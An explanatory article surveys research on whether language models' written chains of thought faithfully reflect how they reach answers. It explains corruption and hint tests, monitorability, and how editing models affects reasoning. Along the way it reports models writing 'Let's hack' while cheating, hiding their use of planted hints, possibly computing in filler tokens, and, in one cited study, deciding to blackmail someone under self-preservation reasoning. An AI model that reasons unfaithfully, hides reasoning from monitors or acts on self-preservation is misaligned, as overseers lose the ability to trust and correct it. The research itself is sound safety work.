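# Measuring whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful to its answer, and how editing the model changes the result

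## What does it mean for written reasoning to be faithful to an answer?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it can use some of that text to work through a problem before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) described it as a series of intermediate steps that lead to the final answer, and showed that a large enough model would write such steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples. Developers have since trained some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. A chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer.

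Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought states that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, finds the hypotenuse by Pythagoras (25 + 144 = 169, whose root is 13), and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm. This reasoning is correct. But the 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks, and a model might well have 30 available from memory before it writes any steps. In that case the answer didn't come from the written steps, even though they would be the same as if it had.

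### Plausible, correct, consistent, faithful

The usual definition of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought reasoning. It comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which discusses explanations of any kind for language-processing models and distinguishes two properties that the literature had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing ties them to the model whose decisions they are supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the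 worst case.

They also distinguish faithfulness from usefulness, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

Faithfulness is different from correctness and agreement. Reasoning is correct if its steps are true and its inferences are good, and it agrees with the answer if its steps lead to the answer the model gives. A reader can check both without access to the model, whereas faithfulness is a relation between the text and a computation that the reader cannot see. Variants of the triangle problem show that reasoning can have one of these properties without the others.

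| What happens | Answer | Steps correct? | Steps and answer agree? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out 13, adds the sides and answers from the sum | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| The model has 30 from memory and writes the same steps anyway | 30 | yes | yes | no |
| The model makes the hypotenuse 16, adds 5 + 12 + 16 and answers from the sum | 33 | no | yes | yes |
| The prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies it without mentioning the source | 32 | no | yes | no |
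| The model writes 16 for the hypotenuse, then adds 13 without comment | 30 | no | in part | no |

Barez and colleagues discuss the copied line and the silent switch from 16 to 13. Real models produce the other kinds too. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers, and altered a digit partway through its working. Sometimes the model carried the error to the end. For 252 + 175 it wrote 352 + 70 = 822, added 5 and answered 827, where the right answer is 427. That answer is wrong, but the reasoning is, so far as anyone can tell, faithful to it. This happened in only 3.3% of the 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand; in 73.3% the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In another 13.3% the text led to one number and the model gave a different one. For 148 + 753 the altered steps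 came to 601, but the model gave the correct answer, 901, which must have come from something outside those steps. A mismatch between steps and answer is therefore decent evidence of unfaithfulness, but the copied 32 shows that the two can match even when the reasoning is unfaithful, so a match is poor evidence of faithfulness.

Barez and colleagues cite an example of correct but unfaithful reasoning from an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on the sum 36 + 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. That method does give 95, but the description leaves out the lookup table. The model gave this account after its answer, so it is not strictly a chain of thought, but it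 shows the same kind of gap between text and computation.

Barez and colleagues want a stricter definition. They call an explanation faithful if it gives a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified picture that keeps the causes that matter. They break this into four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant, so a step fails if negating it would not change the answer. The answer must causally depend on the reasoning, which rules out justifications made up afterwards. The text must be complete, disclosing every critical cause. It must also be sound, meeting the standards of good reasoning.

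Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. It seems better not to require it. Otherwise, the 33 cm answer in the table would count as unfaithful merely for being wrong, and the word "unfaithful" would no longer distinguish an accurate report of bad reasoning from an inaccurate report of any reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly advise against using human-supplied correct answers in tests of faithfulness, because one should be able to interpret a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

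Researchers disagree about how complete a chain of thought must be to count as faithful. A language model computes many things in parallel, so a single line of prose has to leave some of them out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers mistake this incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They think a hint in the prompt can affect the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues require only the critical computations to appear in the text, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree about how much an omission proves. In the example of the copied 32, the omission is strong evidence of unfaithfulness because the missing line is the whole reason for the answer. But when a hint only tips the balance between two sensible readings in a long argument,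 the text might leave it out and still be largely accurate.

This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation to lose some information, so they thought no method would meet a yes-or-no standard. They asked instead how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### The case for reading a model's reasoning

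People care about faithfulness mainly because they hope to oversee models by reading their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes the case for this approach. An automated monitor reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the action or look more closely. Models that cheat on a task or sabotage it often write that they are doing so, in phrases as explicit as "Let's hack".

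Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such a monitor might work. The first is necessity: some tasks can't be done without written reasoning. Within a single pass through the model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and a later layer's result can get back to the earlier layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. The second is propensity: models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Necessity is the stronger reason, because training could remove the tendency. Neither guarantees that the text will include the incriminating part of the reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues concede that some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

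A monitor does not need full faithfulness, only enough information to catch misbehaviour, so some researchers prefer to measure monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) does so through legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needs). Korbak and colleagues treat faithfulness tests as an imperfect stand-in for monitorability, because most use simple question answering and the tests do not separate whether a model needs to write out its reasoning (necessity) from whether it tends to (propensity). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models have become better at answering without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring, but its experiments suggest that developers can preserve monitorability by training for it.

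Many papers treat the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Why a test has to change something

Two rows of the table contain exactly the same text, one faithful and one not, so reading the text carefully cannot tell them apart. Asking experts to rate the explanation doesn't help either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that because nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions,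 and these can give different results.

A researcher can print out every number in an open model, but this doesn't by itself show how the model reached its answer. The numbers include weights, which are set by training and stay fixed while the model runs, and activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the activations fit together in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token starts as a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. Every layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the total equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It does no processing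 of its own, but the layers communicate through it. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from these activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

To find out what the model uses to reach its answer, researchers change the prompt, the written steps, the weights or the activations and observe the effect. Corruption tests cut or alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, while cue tests plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Changes to activations can be very precise. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". A researcher replaces the activations at one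 point in the network with those the model had there while processing the same phrase about Rome. If the output changes to "Italy", that point carried the information about the city's country.

Rewording a question can reveal unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning from the two hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the example the researchers print, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards No and used whatever justification was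 available. Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share that met the researchers' criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes found traces of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. They also caution that consistent behaviour on such a test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

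An intervention can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. Kang and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B normally relies on its written steps, but reaches its answer another way when a step has been tampered with. If so, the tampering is partly why a test finds that the steps don't affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more broadly that existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, because the tests' assumptions fail there. That seems too strong for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can help cause it, but it is a good reason not to take any single score at face value.

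### Four ways of changing a model

Researchers also change models for purposes other than testing an explanation, such as correcting a fact or shifting behaviour. How these changes affect the model's written reasoning is a separate question. Most of them require access to the weights or activations, so the experiments mostly use open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (individual weights), which are noticeably less capable than the strongest current systems.

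A knowledge edit changes one specific fact that a model treats as true. Researchers can make the edit in the model's weights, so that it persists in every later conversation. It is harder to get the model to accept what follows from the new fact. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a model that has newly learned that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should also reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. If the model repeats the new sentence but answers related questions as before, it has only memorised the sentence.

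Researchers can instead make a knowledge edit by stating the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. The edit lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. This is similar to a cue test, and the false line about 32 cm could serve as either. In a cue test, researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought, while in an edit they check whether it reasons from the new fact as it would from any other.

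Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. The researcher adds a vector, usually to the residual stream, so that a layer that would have received *h* receives *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a direction associated with some answer or trait and *α* sets the strength of the steering. This makes it unclear what a faithful chain of thought would look like. A knowledge edit gives the model a new fact that its chain of thought can state as a premise, but steering adds no such premise. If the model writes a tidy argument for the answer it was steered towards, that argument leaves out the effect of the steering.

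Further training also changes the weights, but more broadly, using many examples instead of one fact. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, apply two common forms of it to open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce chosen texts. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of texts, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Sun and colleagues choose the texts by their faithfulness scores, so the training directly targets faithfulness. Developers more often train for something else, such as correct answers, and any effect on faithfulness is a side effect. Korbak and colleagues expect that when only the final answer is rewarded, the only pressure on the chain of thought is to help reach that answer.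 They think rewarding how the reasoning looks might make it a less faithful guide to how the model decides.

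## Does the answer change when the written reasoning is cut or altered?

If a model gives the same answer however badly someone damages its chain of thought, the chain probably didn't produce that answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four corruption tests based on this idea, and most later tests are variations on them. Most of their experiments used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, ranging from school science to algebra word problems. The model is long out of date, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

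### Four kinds of damage

For early answering, the researchers cut the chain of thought after each sentence, starting with an empty chain, and had the model answer from what was left. They counted how often this answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. If a model already gives its final answer after one sentence of four, the other three did not affect that answer. The reasoning therefore counts as more faithful when cutting it often changes the answer. Frequent matches suggest that the model had settled on its answer before it finished writing, which Lanham and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning.

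In the test called "adding mistakes", another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained an error. The tested model then wrote the rest of the reasoning from that point and answered. A changed answer again counts as a sign that the reasoning is faithful. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. It originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the error changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%. The altered text had clearly led it away from the correct 7.2%, which was still on the list and slightly closer to 6%.

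The filler-token test replaces the whole chain of thought with rows of dots. The dots have no content, but each one gives the model another token's worth of computation before it answers. If dots alone raised accuracy, a real chain of thought might be helping for the same reason, and its words might not describe the calculation behind the answer. Lanham and colleagues found no gain in accuracy, which is the result expected if the reasoning is faithful.

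A model could in principle use word choice or punctuation to store information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers had a second model, which had not seen the question, paraphrase the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the tested model continued from there. They left the last sentences out because those nearly always state the answer, and a paraphrase would still reveal it. Rewording keeps the meaning, so a model that relies on the meaning should do just as well afterwards. A drop in accuracy therefore counts against faithfulness, whereas in the first two tests a changed answer counted in favor of it. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks.

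The finding that models gain nothing from filler tokens no longer holds for newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could match a chain of thought on certain tasks, although it didn't help commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths problems answered without any reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* traces the computation inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and finds that information from the question passes through the filler positions on its way to the answer. Transplanting the stored activations at those positions from one problem to another swaps the answers. None of this proves that a model does hidden work behind a real chain of thought, but we can no longer rule that out on the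 grounds that models lack the ability.

The paraphrasing result has held up better. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* compared a model trained on paraphrased reasoning with one trained on the original text. The results suggest that encoded reasoning plays no significant role on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### The area over the curve

Early answering gives a match rate for every point at which the researchers cut the chain. To turn these into one number, Lanham and colleagues plot the match rate against the share of the chain that the model has seen, and take the area over the curve:

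AOC = 1 − (area under the curve)

Suppose a model gives its original answer in 40, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of cases when it sees the first 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its reasoning. The area under this curve divides into four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two endpoints. The heights are 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, which add up to 2.80. The area is therefore 0.25 × 2.80 = 0.70, and the score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

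The score depends on how many answers change and where in the chain they change. In the example, 60% of answers differ between no reasoning and full reasoning. If all of them changed in the first quarter of the chain, the match rates would be 40, 100, 100, 100 and 100%, and the score would fall to 0.075, because the remaining three quarters made no difference. A model whose answer never changes scores 0. Chains differ in length, so Lanham and colleagues calculate a score for each length and average them, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

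Their model scored 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only 0.02 on the easier of two school-science sets. Adding mistakes gave higher scores, 0.52 and 0.07, and ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. The scores probably differ between tasks partly because the model already knew the answers to the science questions. Larger models also tended to score lower. The researchers had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check the scores against, and they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

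### Measuring confidence

A match rate registers only whether the answer flips. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 after the original chain and 0.55 after a corrupted one. The answer is the same, so a yes/no test records no effect, although the corruption destroyed much of the model's confidence. The continuous version of the test measures the drop in the original answer's probability:

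drop = *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*) − *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*′)

Here *q* is the question, *c* the original chain, *c*′ the corrupted chain and *a* the answer the model first gave. In the example the drop is 0.40. A yes/no test of whether the answer changed can also overstate the effect of corrupting the chain. With two possible answers, the answer flips if the probability of *a* falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a drop of only 0.02.

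Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, build a score for individual steps on this idea. They change the numbers in a step by small random amounts, cut the chain right after it, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of the original answer. They do this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

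TTS = ½ ( |drop with intact context| + |drop with damaged context| )

The second term matters for steps that repeat earlier work. For example, a step might correctly recheck a sum. If everything before it is intact, altering the check might lower the answer's probability only from 0.98 to 0.97, so the first term alone would make the check look useless. If the earlier numbers are wrong, altering the check might lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.10. The score averages the two drops, 0.01 and 0.50, to give 0.255.

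Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, and the researchers call such steps decorative. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced it. The score therefore identifies steps that a model can do without, but the model may still have used those steps when they were present.

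Probabilities have a weakness of their own near 0 and 1. If corruption lowers a model's confidence from 99.99% to 99.9%, the drop is 0.0009, although the chance of a wrong answer has risen tenfold. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this by working with logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Their margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one, and their measure is the percentage of the margin that corruption removes:

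NLDD = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

With two possible answers, the fall from 99.99% to 99.9% reduces the margin from 9.2 to 6.9, which gives an NLDD of 25. A value of 100 means that the corruption wiped out the model's preference for the correct answer, 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative value means that the model became more confident. Ye and colleagues also divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to make different models comparable, but this doesn't change the NLDD because both margins are divided by the same number.

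### The reasoning horizon

Ye and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic puzzles about invented categories, and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They altered one step of the written reasoning and deleted everything after it. For example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". On GSM8K, the average NLDD was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On the logic puzzles, Gemma got 99% of answers right and its NLDD was −52.5.

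Gemma's score of −52.5 means that altering the chain of thought affected the model's confidence considerably, though in an unexpected direction. A model that ignored the text would score close to zero, so the negative score doesn't support their conclusion that Gemma didn't depend on it. Zhao and colleagues take absolute values for this reason.

The paper's main finding is a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85% of the chain's length, after which steps have little or even negative effect on the answer. The horizon is the step, excluding the first, where corruption produces the highest average NLDD. The horizons listed for each model and task vary more widely than that range. They are at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K and step 9 or 11 of 12 on bracket matching. On the logic puzzles, the horizon is step 11 of 16 for Gemma but step 16 of 16 for the other two models, so they have no reasoning after it.

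The definition also guarantees that scores fall after the horizon, because the horizon is the step with the highest score. Only the size of the fall is informative. Gemma's peak score on the logic puzzles was already negative, at −22.9, and later reached −120.2, so in absolute value the text's influence grew after the horizon.

When the score does fall to about zero, as it does late in some GSM8K chains, the model may already have all the information it needs. For example, once a chain has worked out that the sides add up to 30 cm, damaging a later sentence that repeats the total removes no information. The horizon may just be the point where the chain stops working out results and starts restating them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish this kind of redundancy from a real lack of reliance on the step.

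Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with later steps tending to score higher. But their design has its own bias because it forces the model to answer immediately after the step being scored. *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out that if a chain has one decisive sentence, answers forced at any point before it will be poor, so the test cannot determine how important the earlier sentences were. In the triangle problem, the decision to use Pythagoras is essential, but a model that has to answer right after making it doesn't yet have three sides to add. Neither pattern is good evidence about which part of a chain matters most.

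### The long drafts of reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought that return to earlier steps and may contain several candidate answers. They then write a separate reply, which often explains further before giving the final answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, call the chain of thought a thinking draft. They tested whether the draft's conclusion depends on its steps and whether the final answer depends on the draft. They used six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simpler factual questions from MMLU.

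To test the reasoning steps, Xiong and colleagues inserted a passage that appeared to reread the answer options but got them wrong. In one version, the passage moved every label along by one, so that the text of option A now belonged to B. The model should either accept the new labels and move its conclusion along by one letter, or notice and reject the error and keep its original conclusion. They count both responses as faithful, so their test, unlike the one with added mistakes, does not penalise a model for catching the error. A model is unfaithful if, for example, it carries on as if it had accepted the passage but still reaches its old conclusion.

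The models behaved faithfully in 46 to 58% of cases on average on GPQA, and in 49 to 68% on MMLU. The rate depended heavily on how the false passage was framed. With shifted labels on GPQA, QwQ-32B was faithful in 40% of cases when the passage read as an ordinary next step and in 69% when it read as a change of mind. Models seem to attend more closely after a signal that they are about to reconsider.

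To test whether the final answer follows the draft, the researchers gave the draft a new conclusion. Some versions only asserted a different answer, while others gave reasons for it. Averaged over these versions, the final answers on GPQA matched the new conclusion only 20% of the time for QwQ-32B and 46% for the most consistent model. The smallest model adopted an asserted conclusion 23% of the time when it could write an explanation before answering, and 77% of the time when it had to answer immediately. The model therefore does some further reasoning in its reply, which a monitor that reads only the draft will miss.

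QwQ's low match rate of 20% is poor evidence that its drafts misrepresent how it reaches its answers. The new conclusion came at the end of a long draft that otherwise still supported the old answer. A model that disregards one unsupported sentence and follows the argument before it is relying on its draft. Xiong and colleagues grant that this can make answers more accurate, but they score it as unfaithful because they want drafts that people can use to monitor and control a model, which is a reasonable goal.

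### Necessity and sufficiency

Outsiders usually cannot read the probabilities or logits of closed commercial models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a test that needs only the model's answers, which let them include models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the 16 they compared. They delete one sentence of the reasoning at a time. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. They also present each sentence without the others, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer on their own. The combined score is

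SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six steps, two of which change the answer when deleted and one of which is enough by itself to produce the answer, the score is 2/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.28. A chain scores highly only if deleting individual steps changes the answer and no single step is enough to produce it.

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | film-review sentiment | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |
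| Claude Opus 4.6 | GSM8K | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GSM8K | 3.6% | 93.4% | 0.002 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | film-review sentiment | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | GSM8K | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | film-review sentiment | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that the main exceptions are o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Both parts of this conclusion are doubtful. The prompt for the sufficiency test contains the review as well as the instruction to judge from one step only, so GPT-5.4's 98% mostly shows that it can tell whether a review is positive.

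With the review in the prompt, o4-mini recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would recover it about half the time because a review is either positive or negative. o4-mini probably often returned nothing that the researchers' program could read as an answer, and the program counted this as a different answer. A similar fault in how the program read Claude Opus's answers on a news-sorting task had already put necessity at 73%, and fixing it lowered the figure to 3.5%. The high scores for o4-mini should not count as evidence of faithful reasoning until someone has checked the raw output.

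The low scores have a different problem, which is that the written reasoning may be redundant. Suppose a chain of thought contains two complete calculations of the triangle's perimeter. Deleting any one sentence leaves at least one calculation that still gives 30 cm, so each sentence scores zero for necessity even if the model takes its answer entirely from the text.

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection. They argue that a model with *k* independent routes to the answer can have a necessity of at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality sets an upper limit on *k*, so a necessity of 0.1% implies at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as the triangle shows.

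Basu and Chakraborty found that on GSM8K, writing a chain of thought raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. The chain as a whole helped, although hardly any sentence in it seemed necessary. They call this scaffolding and take it to mean that the steps are interchangeable. But a chain that states its answer at the end would give the same result, because most deletions would leave that statement in place.

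### When the last line states the answer

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much a stated final answer in the reasoning affects the model's answer. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, worked solutions to GSM8K problems that ended with a line of the form "The answer is X", and corrupted different parts of them. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. Corrupting the last third, which changed X, cut accuracy from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the larger drop therefore seems to come from the changed answer line rather than from important computation happening at the end.

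Garcia then varied the reasoning and the last line separately. The model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the last line was correct, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong. For a small model reading a finished solution, the last line mattered far more than the reasoning before it.

The effect is weaker in larger models. When given correct working and a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. The thinking-draft experiments, in which Xiong and colleagues tested four models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, show a similar trend. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model immediately adopted a merely asserted conclusion in 77% of cases, compared with 40% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

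These results concern how a model reads a completed chain, which may differ from how it uses its own chain while writing it. Garcia found that when models wrote the reasoning themselves, they had settled on their answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Garcia recommends that anyone running a corruption test check how well the model does from the question alone, record where the chain states its answer, and corrupt every position in the chain instead of a chosen few.

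### Repairs and unnatural text

A model that keeps writing after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning may correct it, as GPT-OSS-20B usually did in Kang and colleagues' addition experiment. Lanham and colleagues' scoring would treat every such correction as a sign that the model was ignoring its reasoning, even though the model had to read the incorrect step to correct it.

Cutting the chain short and requiring an immediate answer leaves the model no room to repair the reasoning, but it also produces text unlike the model's normal input, because an argument stops midway and a conclusion follows at once. This might prompt the model to reach its answer another way, as Kang and colleagues suspect tampering does. It might also lower accuracy simply because the text is unusual, which would make the reasoning look more important than it was.

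One alternative to truncating the chain is to replace a single step. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced the tokens of one step with a passage of the same length from another problem. Across 1,733 cases, replacing a step of the type under study changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing another step in the same chain lowered accuracy by only about two points. Redundancy is still a problem, since the intact steps can supply much of what the replaced step contained.

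*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether artificial text weakens an intervention. The researchers used scenarios in which a reasoning model may decide to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves or took them from other chains of thought. For the rest, they had the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail, and the model often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. The model's own continuations had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. So when an artificial edit fails to change an answer, the reason may be the edit itself.

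A related problem with deletion is that a model may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerated the text repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared, and compared what the model decided with and without it. Deleting a sentence once had made all types of sentence look about equally important. With the stricter procedure, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision, although a reader would naturally take them as the model's motive.

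Resampling of this kind takes a lot of compute, at 100 continuations per sentence in these experiments. Its results also depend on what else the model could have written. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model working out whether a logical expression is true. A strong enough model will reach the right answer when it restarts from any step, so no step appears necessary, including the ones it actually used.

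## Does the reasoning mention the hint that moved the answer?

In a cue test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and leave the chain of thought unedited. The model writes all of the reasoning itself, so the result doesn't depend on how it responds to text that someone else has altered.

### How the test works

Suppose the triangle problem is multiple choice, with 17, 25, 30 and 32 cm as options A to D. The researcher first asks the question without a hint, and the model correctly answers C. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model still answers C, or switches to A or B, the researcher discards the case because there is no sign that the hint moved the answer toward D. If the model switches to D, the researcher reads the chain of thought. A remark that the professor is probably right counts as acknowledgement. If the model instead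 makes the sides add up to 32 cm and never mentions the professor, the researcher counts the case as hidden cue use.

If a model switches to the hinted option on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 chains of thought, its acknowledgement rate is 25% and its rate of hidden cue use is 75%. The other 60 questions do not affect the score, so a model that rarely follows hints can still score badly.

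*CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest wrong answers and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so a wrong answer is easier to attribute to the hint. The questions are open-ended because a model guessing among four options would pick the hinted one a quarter of the time.

Models give varying answers to the same question, so some switches would happen anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for this by sampling many answers with and without the hint. If the model gives the hinted answer at rate *p*₁ with the hint and *p*₀ without it, the share of hinted answers that the hint must have influenced is at least

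R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

With rates of 40% and 10%, R is 0.75. A faithful model would have to acknowledge the hint in at least 75% of the chains that reach the hinted answer. A model that does so in 60% of them scores 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. Many hint tests ask each question only once with the hint and once without, so they count some chance changes of answer as unacknowledged use of the hint.

### The first results

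The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. To create one hint, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, according to Barez and colleagues. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. The models' chains of thought gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

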